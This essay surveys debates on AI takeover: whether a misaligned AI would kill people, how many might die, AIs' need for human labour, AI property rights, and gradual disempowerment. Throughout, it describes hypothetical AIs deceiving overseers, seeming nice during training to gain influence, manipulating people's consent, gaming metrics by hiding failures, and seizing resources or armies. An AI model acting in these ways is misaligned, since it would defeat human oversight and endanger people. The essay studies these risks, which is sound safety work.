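A sincere promise would not be enough, because the people who made it will retire and their successors may think differently. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this bargaining model to humans and AIs with broadly human capabilities, and argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between them. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or to understand how it works, and a sudden jump in its capabilities could make an agreement out of date. He proposes remedies including better measurement and a cap on improvements in AI capabilities. Either would help with a deal like the one in the example, and the cap is roughly what the first AI wants.

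### Rivals that already exist

Killing humans could cripple a rival AI that still relied on human engineers and soldiers, but it would do little against a finished rival with its own robots and power stations. An AI that needs several years to win the trust of governments may also run out of time if a competitor is a few months behind, as one is when U3 attacks.

It is uncertain how close the competitors would be. In companion material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a human at Go, and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class when they came out. They also argue that small differences between systems can have very large effects, as in nuclear chain reactions. After 100 rounds, a reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average shrinks to about 13% of its original size, while one with an average of 1.02 grows about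 sevenfold.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that one AI system will cross a boundary like this ahead of the others, but they say their argument doesn't require it. Such a lead can also be short. As they acknowledge, many other developers later caught up with ChatGPT. An AI that was alone for only a year would have to act within that year.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing in the long run by developing a few days faster, but if two of them were at war, those days could give one a much larger share of everything. An AI at war might therefore take resources that people needed, or build so fast that it ruined their habitat. People could die this way without being holdouts or even taking a side.

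He also thinks weaker AIs could kill many people during a takeover. They might carry out threats to make humans back down, or have no reliable way to stop humans from being a threat except by killing them. Soares's worry about clever antagonists seems most convincing when the AI is strong enough to attack but too weak to supervise the survivors.

In his reply, Soares says he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the AI faces no deadline, and the remaining danger to it is a rival AI that humans have yet to build. But an AI with such an advantage could probably control the chip factories too. Killing people and sparing them would then both be very safe for it, and the inequality would depend on differences in risk too small for anyone to estimate.

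### An AI that still needs people

A deadline gives an AI a reason to attack early, but the AI cannot safely kill the workers who keep it running until it can replace them. AI Impacts points out that people also make its new GPUs, through one of the most complicated supply chains. Unless the AI had already tested its ability to do their work, its future would depend on skills it had never used.

An AI could practise making semiconductors first, but people would notice that much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also persuade or coerce the skilled workers, but it would need all the relevant ones, and they are spread across many countries. A commenter complains that AI Impacts never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so misses obvious partial solutions. The commenter still agrees that an AI would need a habitable Earth for more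 than zero days, and asks how many.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AIs as self-sufficient if their robot economy would let them go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. AIs would have to reach this point before wiping everyone out. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks they could plausibly take over and keep robust control while people still did important physical work. The need for human labour is therefore a much better argument against early extinction than against early takeover.

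Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or the human body's ability to work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that had to return to the factory for repairs every week would not be much use. Cotra believes that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. She also thinks a superintelligence might develop tiny self-copying machines instead of humanoid robots.

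They also disagree about how many people an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain today's AIs, and she wants researchers to track the number as it falls. Once it reached the thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. U3 keeps a workforce of this kind. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world and need people on site, at a mine in Chile, for example.

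A post from Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the change into stages that fit the inequality fairly well. Before "adequacy", removing humans from a sector stops production completely, so h is 100% for an AI that couldn't keep running without their work. After adequacy, machines can continue production without people, though poorly. At "supremacy", production would rise if people left, because the machines would no longer have to spend resources on working with them, and h would be zero or less. Cotra expects that by the time AIs reach supremacy in producing AI, every country will rely on a fully automated military and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to. An AI at that stage would lose nothing by killing people, but living humans would also be far less of a threat to it.

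Human help could include trade as well as maintenance. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that if AIs had economic rights, they and humans would gain far more from trade than from war. Trade would raise h for as long as people had something to sell. A commenter asks whether capable AIs with property rights would end up owning everything, in which case the protection might not last.

### Whether people would have time to rebel

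*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that humans would see a conventional robot industry being built and could attack it before it was finished. The post suggests that an AI might first take power in one country through human puppets, then build there in secret for about a year. Chip factories would be the hardest part. The industry would eventually have to be about as large as the world economy, which would be difficult to hide. The time needed to build it would also give other AIs a chance to take over other countries.

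Some commenters thought an AI could start with much less. One imagined a server, a few solar panels and a single remote-controlled robot that builds a second from old car parts. The two would then build more. Another replied that each generation would be less precise than the last and that the original would wear out. Chips would still be the main obstacle, though someone suggested that robots could make them with slower, simpler machines that human companies reject as too expensive. Even a commenter sympathetic to the plan agreed that one robot wouldn't get much done. An AI without a rival close behind would be much safer waiting until it had more robots.

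In another exchange, one commenter argued that an AI need not kill everyone at once, since it could weaken civilisation until nobody could threaten it, then deal with the survivors. Another thought this riskier, because survivors might understand what was happening and rebel. The reply was that people are bad at rebelling, since many dislike how corporations behave today but cannot stop it, and that if superintelligent AIs ran those corporations, anyone who objected would be dismissed as a conspiracy theorist.

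The commenter who had raised the possibility of rebellion conceded that individuals probably wouldn't manage it, but thought large nuclear powers might. If the United States saw a misaligned AI taking over another country, it might decide that an all-out strike was its only option. His opponent answered that any country wanting to keep its independence would have to give up AI and fall behind the countries that used it. He added that a country wouldn't know whether an AI was misaligned when the AI took over decisions. His example was an AI-run hedge fund that buys companies and hands more of their management to AI. The companies do better, their share prices rise, and no legislator wants to intervene.

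The first commenter eventually accepted that an advanced AI would find a way to grow without provoking air strikes, and that its robots would have to look peaceful, like ordinary factory workers. If the AI has enough time, this is a fairly good answer to the worry that people would attack a visible robot industry. People could watch the factories being built for years without seeing a reason to bomb them, especially if they were shareholders who profited from them.

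## Whether an AI already in control has a reason to kill

An AI that had no rival, controlled every chip factory and had robots to do all its work would no longer need to persuade anyone, and nobody could threaten it. It might still kill people, even those who had agreed to everything it asked, because they live on land it could build on and need a climate that unlimited industrial growth would destroy. The AI Consensus-1 has roughly this motive in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

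In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives a general argument that an AI indifferent to people would still have a reason to kill them. It would want energy, because energy would help it do almost anything faster or better. It could burn living things for fuel, or surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth. Soares doesn't expect it to mine asteroids and leave Earth alone, as people often suggest, because it could use both. It would take anything that yielded more energy than it took to collect.

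An AI with such long-term plans would gain little from the fuel. Soares, citing a figure from memory, says that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and the AI could burn it only once. Paul Christiano, in reply, calls this gain a rounding error. He thinks it is much more plausible that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate and kill people incidentally.

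### How many people a takeover might kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then alive die in expectation, and there is about a 25% chance of extinction. "In expectation" means on average across the possible outcomes, so a coin toss between everyone dying and nobody dying would also give 50%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he doubts that moving the figure from 25% to 90% should change what most people do about AI.

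Greenblatt considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No figure given, but about 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |

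The extinction figures come to about 23% (15%, plus 4%, plus 5% of the remaining 85%), which is close to his overall 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points, for a total of about 50%.

Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of growth. But he thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. After allowing for AIs that care a good deal more and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people.

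He thinks an active wish to kill is unlikely but possible. Training data is full of material about humans, so an AI could end up with goals that concern them in particular. Rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI would count as death under his definition. So would copying people's minds into computers without their consent, unless those people would be fine with it on reflection.

Deaths during the takeover are the hardest to estimate, and Greenblatt thinks they could range from almost nobody to most of humanity. Like Christiano, he thinks a weaker AI has more reason to kill, because it is less sure of winning otherwise. If the AI's control is still incomplete after the takeover, it might also kill to keep that control. But sparing people could help it keep human allies for a while. U3, the AI in Clymer's story, has reasons both to kill people and to spare them.

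A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that nearly any AI would benefit from mass killing unless it was so powerful that it could ignore humanity. Greenblatt replied that if an AI is gaining power slowly, killing people early might only provoke a stronger response. He also pointed out that by the time the killing starts in *AI 2027*, it hardly affects the AIs' chances of success. If persuasion has already given an AI control of the armies, mass killing may never help it take over.

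Greenblatt also finds human coups somewhat reassuring, because they usually kill a small share of the population. Other commenters objected that coup leaders want a country to govern, or at least need to sell its minerals to foreigners who might impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI with its own robots would have neither reason for restraint. Greenblatt accepts that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a general, but he still gives the comparison some weight.

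### The cost of keeping people alive

The main disadvantage to the AI of sparing humanity would be delay. Greenblatt expects it to set back industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Even a short delay would lose the AI some resources, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. But he puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI would eventually have. As a rough check, if the resources within reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, the AI would lose a ten-billionth of them by waiting a year.

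In his account, the AI would build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause if necessary to move people into them, and then continue. The people would survive, but the oceans might not. Preserving Earth as a place to live would take longer, probably less than a year and almost certainly less than three. Even then, he thinks the AI would give up around a billionth of its resources. Keeping people only as digital copies could take even less, perhaps a trillionth.

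Keeping people alive would take so few of an AI's resources that caring about them very slightly could be reason enough to do it. The AI might care because of something it picked up in training. It might also expect others, such as aliens it met later, to give it something in return for keeping people alive. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade", in which parties who cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. He guesses that about 60% of his confidence in a slight motive comes from trade of some kind, which makes it rather speculative, even compared with other arguments on the subject.

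A slight motive to spare people could still fail to save them. An impatient AI might not accept a month's delay. Several AIs competing to expand might each see slowing down as too risky, although a group able to make binding agreements could avoid this. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, much as human organisations tend to neglect easy tasks that matter very little to them.

### When a tiny share is still a galaxy

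Even a billionth of an AI's resources could be worth more to it than human survival. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, a commenter supposed that preserving Earth would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion. That galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, which the AI could use for something it wants more. The commenter, who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose the extra galaxy every time.

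The same commenter added that a weak preference might not last through a long plan, because the AI would have many chances to choose something else. For example, if an AI made 20 separate decisions with a 90% chance (an invented figure) of sparing people in each, it would spare them every time in only about 12% of cases. An AI that acted on slight motives might also have others that were worse for people, such as a slight wish to make Earth more beautiful or more law-abiding by its own standards.

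Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant something different: being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that is. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good they can would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. He concedes that an AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to spare humans, who just happened to be using some of the matter first.

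The commenter agreed that this describes how some people behave but thought it a poor description of AIs trained by trial and error. Another thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of treating very large quantities as much the same. Greenblatt answered that a superintelligence could have strange preferences and still not value galaxies in proportion to their number. Neither side had any evidence about the values of a superintelligence, and experiments on current systems would not settle what those values would become once an AI had the resources of a universe.

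Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough about human survival to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people from about 25% to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%.

A reader on Redwood Research's site was even more pessimistic, putting the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's original 85% with 12% would leave only about a 10% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt's estimate therefore depends far more on whether AIs care at all than on whether the delay lasts a month or a year.

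In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is relatively small. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For an AI that had enclosed the Sun, leaving a gap for Earth would be like the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would power all of them, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

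### Christiano and Soares on the odds

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's budget is about $100 a year. People already pay more than that to protect the environment, to treat fictional characters well and to respect gods that most of them don't believe in. He therefore thinks even a tiny preference for or against humans would matter more than the resources.

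Arnault's $77 and Christiano's $100 are nearly the same sum, but the examples support opposite conclusions. Arnault ignores a request that doesn't interest him, while humanity has so many interests that it spends a few dollars on almost anything. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and he knows of no plausible account of their psychology that would make him confident they wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that built them. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that they care to 50%, but not to 10%.

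Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In reply to Christiano, he says an AI is moderately likely to care about something similar to humans. But he expects it to make an improved version of whatever it cares about, and he would not count that as humanity surviving. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature, decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and are left with something that only resembles the original.

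Soares and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Soares wrote his post to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and Christiano thinks this could happen but is less likely than several other causes of mass death. Soares also says he has not thought much about whether people might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and is not confident that they wouldn't. He cares mainly about the rest of the universe, which humanity would lose in any of these cases. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

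No one can be very sure of these numbers. In the same discussion, one commenter put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then later lowered it to about 20%.

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects the outcome to be much closer to all or nothing. He puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, at 29%. He gives an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

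Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if an AI's industry began to boil the oceans. They would either win before the AI had a decisive advantage or lose, and the AI would then exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He loosely compares this to fatal airliner crashes. About half of these crashes kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

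Levin thinks people would die passively only if an AI took all their power almost instantly. But an AI could also take that power slowly, through persuasion. In *AI 2027* this takes years, and by the end nobody is organising any resistance. Such an AI would not need to exterminate a rebellious population, and whether it stopped before the oceans boiled would depend on its values.

### Getting rich without violence

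An AI might never try to seize all the power. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that even those with the wrong goals could pursue them openly and would have less reason to deceive people. In online discussions, Matthew Barnett has also argued that powerful AIs could sell their labour and become far richer than humans. Overthrowing the legal system would be an extra step with its own risks. An AI would have no reason to attack people who are too weak to stop it, just as Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker.

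Barnett thinks AIs would want secure property for their own protection. An AI that is powerful today will become obsolete when a better one arrives, so it has reason to dislike a system that robs the weak. He compares this to the position of people over 80. Younger people could vote to take all of the older group's savings, but anyone who expected to grow old would worry about being next. Humans would live on investments and pensions instead of wages, as many retired people already do.

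In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring claims for injury, to protect trade between humans and AIs. They don't think these rights would be enough on their own, because a catastrophic conflict could still happen in several ways. They also consider placing legal duties on AIs.

Yudkowsky's reply to the argument from trade is probably the best one. He accepts the principle of comparative advantage, that a country that is better at making everything still gains from trading with a less productive one. In his example in *The Sun is big*, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, one needs 26 hours and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, the times fall to 25 and 45 hours.

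But the arithmetic of trade between two countries assumes that both go on existing, and it doesn't compare the profit from trading with a country to the profit from taking its land. Yudkowsky points out that horses were sent to glue factories after cars arrived, because their work was no longer always worth the hay. Many of the horses still alive are kept because people like them. European settlers could also gain more by taking land from Native Americans than by trading with them. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that once an AI can turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner, it has no economic reason to keep the human.

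Suppose a farmer's work is worth $20,000 a year to an AI, while solar panels on his farm would earn it $1 million. The AI has to buy or rent the farm if the law holds, which may make the farmer very rich, but it can take the farm for nothing if it can safely ignore the law. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that trade alone won't keep property rights secure, though it doesn't refute Barnett where they are secure. AIs could also protect property among themselves and exclude humans, as colonial powers often did with the people they conquered. Barnett's comparison with old people is weaker here, because young people will grow old themselves but AIs will never become human.

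Property rights would also have to cover more than land. An AI could buy every factory site honestly and still heat the planet until nobody could live on it, unless the law limited the heat its factories released.

Barnett has a professional interest in AI development. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of Mechanize, a company whose work, they write, critics expect to destroy the world. That interest doesn't make Barnett's argument wrong, and the argument applies to a case that Greenblatt's estimate leaves out. Greenblatt does not count it as a takeover if AIs gain power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, so AIs that became rich honestly could own nearly everything without adding to his 50% estimate.

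## Scenarios in which people hand over control and no killing is needed

People could lose control without any AI trying to take it. A company replaces a manager with an AI because the AI does the job better, a ministry does the same with a whole department, and after enough of these decisions very little depends on what people want.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace this process through the economy, culture and the state. They give two reasons why these institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting products. The institutions also need people to do the work, which protects people even when nobody intends it to. For example, a government that let its taxpayers starve would lose its tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody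 has ever seen a society without it.

### An economy without workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, drivers and baristas bring to the customer, most of them working for their own benefit. The customer can pay for it because he has a job too.

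Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do both, and almost any other mental work as well.

The handover could begin with routine business decisions. A haulage company might let an AI plan its routes, then choose its suppliers, then hire its drivers. A manager has to approve each decision, which takes a day. A competitor drops the approval step, answers customers within a minute and wins their contracts. The company can either drop the step too or lose more business. Its manager may understand what is happening and still have no better option.

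Other incentives also encourage people to hand over control. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers have to pay a minimum wage and social contributions for a person, but the law imposes few similar costs on the use of AI. People also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to replace. If a student thinks AI will soon do all translation, they are less likely to learn a language, which leaves fewer human translators to go back to if the AI turns out badly.

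Voters might not get much warning from wages, because their pay could be rising faster than ever when they most need to worry. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People stay rich, perhaps through shares or a state income, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains for human goods because other customers pay more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Much of the remedy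 it proposes comes near the end of that path, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people have what they need.

### Beliefs and governments that do not need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat songs, customs and beliefs as competing to spread from person to person. Some spread because they are useful, like a good recipe, and others by exploiting human weaknesses. But even very harmful beliefs have needed living believers, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them.

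AI could weaken this limit because AI systems can write a song, recommend it and discuss it with each other. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it has spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

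People also have ordinary reasons to let AI into their private lives. Many want more affection and patience than they get from others, and an AI can supply both at any hour. Once most of someone's friends use AI to follow the news or arrange their social lives, refusing to use it becomes lonely.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and administrators, so even some authoritarian ones have had reason to educate their citizens and extend their rights. States that live on oil revenue depend on their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a state that lived on the profits of AI companies.

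Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An automated force would weaken this check, and better surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it started. Elections could continue, but ministers might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. If the laws became complicated enough, citizens would need an AI to explain their rights.

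### When one institution tries to rescue another

A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would make people more dependent on a government that needs them less. Suppose a woman used to pay $10,000 a year in tax and now receives $20,000. The government would once have lost money if she left the country, but now it would save money. She can still vote, but she can no longer threaten to withhold anything the government needs.

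Other remedies have similar problems. A government that regulated AI-made films and news to protect its citizens would gain power over what they hear about the government itself. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more susceptible to whatever AI had persuaded them to believe.

Meanwhile, companies can spend the profits from replacing workers on lobbying against limits and on making the replacement seem normal. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. An AI company that succeeded would have even more money for its next campaign.

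Even if no AI sought power, each system might do exactly what its owner asked while the owners collectively lost control of the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates to represent people. They regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

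### Christiano's two endings

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had described a similar decline six years earlier. It distinguishes persuading a voter, Bob, to support a candidate, Alice, from helping him decide whether he should. An AI can learn to persuade Bob by trying different messages and keeping the ones that work, but it cannot learn this way whether electing Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants, because the answer takes years to appear and is hard to measure. Christiano therefore expects machine learning to make us much better at reaching goals we can measure quickly than the goals we actually have.

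A police force might judge its AI by how many complaints the force receives. At first, the AI reduces complaints by preventing crime, but later it may find that hiding its failures or discouraging complaints works better. Advisers could manipulate investors into believing that their money is having the effect they wanted. This is persuasion on a huge scale, although nobody planned it as a way to take over the world.

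Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". People do get richer for a while, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some countries slow down but quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Most people may never agree that they have lost control.

His other ending is "going out with a bang". Training might produce some AIs that seek influence, since such AIs have a good reason to do well in training. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem nice, the influence-seeking ones will learn to seem nice. They do useful work until society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start a cascade of failures, after which the influence-seeking AIs would have no reason to obey people again.

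Christiano also thinks people could lose control in this way without an obvious catastrophe. Military leaders might give an order and find that the machines ignore it. Any response would depend on the same machines. Nobody dies, but only because people have already handed over the weapons. An AI in charge of an army might never need to use it, much as a government with a loyal army rarely has to use it against its citizens.

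In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagines AIs running factories, data centres and most investment firms before anything goes badly wrong. Other AIs do most of the monitoring, because people can no longer follow the details. He expects AIs to become collectively able to take over even if the future goes well. In that case, people wait until they are confident that the AIs would not try before letting them gain that ability.

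Once people have delegated most work to AIs, changing course might be nearly impossible. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. People who later wanted to undo it would have no other way to get the work done, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose them.

### Extinction that nobody intended

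People can hand over control willingly and still all die. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort possible extinctions by whether states, institutions, individuals, AIs or nobody intended to kill. In their first story, nobody has the goal of killing humans.

In the story, customers come to prefer machines to human staff because machines are more patient. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people think of them as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people are arguing about whether robots are sentient, and the robots join in, since some owners have trained them to argue for robot rights. More and more places grant those rights. AI politicians begin as advisers to human politicians, who all but promise to approve whatever the AI recommends. The economy improves, and some countries eventually let AIs stand for office.

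In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them. They soon do nearly all valuable work, and people become a minority of both consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels earns more than farming it, so food becomes scarce. Pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people. Some humans protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people starve or die from other effects of the machine economy.

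The killing of the protesters fits poorly in a story about unintentional extinction. Critch and Tsimerman count an extinction as intentional if it results from an intent to kill, even an intent to kill only some people. They can reasonably reply that most of the deaths come from hunger and pollution, which nobody designed to kill people. Still, the machines do use force against the few humans who try to take back political control, and it is unclear from the story whether the economy would have continued unchanged if those protests had succeeded.

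The politics is probably the least convincing part. People would have to give large numbers of robots the vote and then, while they still had a majority, fail to protect enough farmland to feed themselves. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to avoid, not an inevitability. But in a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Andrew Critch put about a 50% chance on humanity gradually giving up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last humans would die between 2040 and 2050.

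An AI in full control could cause the same physical effects through industrial expansion. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, though, no single AI can stop the expansion, even if it slightly wants to keep people alive, because a robot that refused to build on a wheat field would lose the contract to another robot.

### Competition and manipulated consent

People might hand over control because they are outcompeted or because an AI deceives them. Under competitive pressure, the haulage manager could read a full and honest account of where automation was heading and still drop the approval step. If an AI had faked the safety record that led him to trust it, the same account would probably make him switch it off.

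In January 2026, the campaign groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, a website to track how close AI is to being able to take over. In its scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, an AI gains people's consent by manipulating them. It uses communication, long-term planning and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving it access or help. The site claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have certain dangerous capabilities, but it does not predict that a takeover would happen this way.

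The capabilities it lists for the scenario include hacking and self-proliferation, an AI's ability to spread copies of itself. Both also appear on its list for takeover with weapons of mass destruction. So even a scenario named after persuasion requires an AI that can do much more than persuade.

Nobody knows how capable the AI would have to be. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) acknowledges that researchers have hardly analysed takeover scenarios scientifically and don't know where the danger thresholds are. At launch, the site gave an AI a full score on one measure if it succeeded half the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that his organisation did not consider this enough for a takeover and was using 40 hours as a working lower bound, though he added that this was more of an initial guess. A week after the launch, the site switched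 to 40 hours.

An AI that relied on manipulation might need to deceive only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that existing chatbots can already exploit some people's wish for love, religious awe or a sense of superiority, so a superintelligence would easily attract a large following. It also questions whether an AI would need a following at first if it could persuade the head of an AI company. Like lobbying ministers and generals, this approach would target a few powerful people and risk exposure.

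Competition and manipulation are likely to overlap. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* deceives its overseers, but many people rely on it simply because it is useful and China is close behind. Christiano's police AI deceives the public because deception improves its score, not because it plans to take over. A government trying to prevent a handover would need to know which problem it had. Exposing a lie could lead people to withdraw consent they had been manipulated into giving, but it would do little for a company losing customers to automated competitors.

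### Holdouts, fading influence and rivals

Competition can shift control to AI even if some people never agree to hand it over. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make all its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other insists on human approval and grows by 5%. After 50 years, AI makes the decisions for about 91% of their combined business.

But the company with human managers has also grown, to about eleven times its original size. It has lost most of its market share but is still independent. Its owners would be in trouble mainly if they had to bid against the automated company for something scarce, such as land or electricity. Some holdouts also have more power than their economic size suggests. A country that banned automated ministries and fell behind might still have nuclear missiles, and it could threaten to use them if its neighbours' factories were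 ruining its climate.

Incentives are more dependable than persuasion in that they don't fade when the conversation ends. A manager who reads something alarming about AI still faces the same pressure from competitors to use it. A journalist may also find no lie to expose, since the AI really is cheaper.

A tax on automated work, a court ruling that made directors personally liable for an AI's mistakes, or a large enough scandal could make human managers the cheaper choice within a year. Christiano expects some alarming failures along the way, such as an automated company that disappears with its customers' money. He also worries that people might handle small failures so well that they never experience a medium-sized one, which could have frightened them into doing more.

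A rival AI is much less of a problem for an economy run by many AIs than for a single AI ruler. In such an economy it is one more competitor, so nobody needs to kill people to stop them from building it. Building it won't give people back their control if they can no longer decide how anyone uses it.

That last condition may not hold. A group of people might still build an AI that was loyal to them and nearly as capable as the others. It could earn money for them and warn them about bad deals, as Elara-3 warns the American government in AI Futures Project's scenario. A handover to many AIs avoids killing motivated by protecting a monopoly on power, but competition between the AIs could still turn into a war that killed a lot of people.

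### Whether honest AIs would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) questions whether the process could disempower everyone, including the people at the top. People who lose their wages can still own companies, and AI could invest their money for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Suppose AIs received 80% of all income and humans 20%. A 50% tax on the AIs' share, paid out to people, would raise the human share to 60%.

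The essay expects ordinary people to lose a great deal, because only a small fraction of them own much capital. But it treats this as a concentration of power among humans, with some people still in control. The essay estimates that if developers solve alignment, total human disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

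Ownership may be less secure than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. When the economy changes quickly, an owner of old assets can miss most of the growth. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so the case is better evidence that particular owners can lose power than that all humans can.

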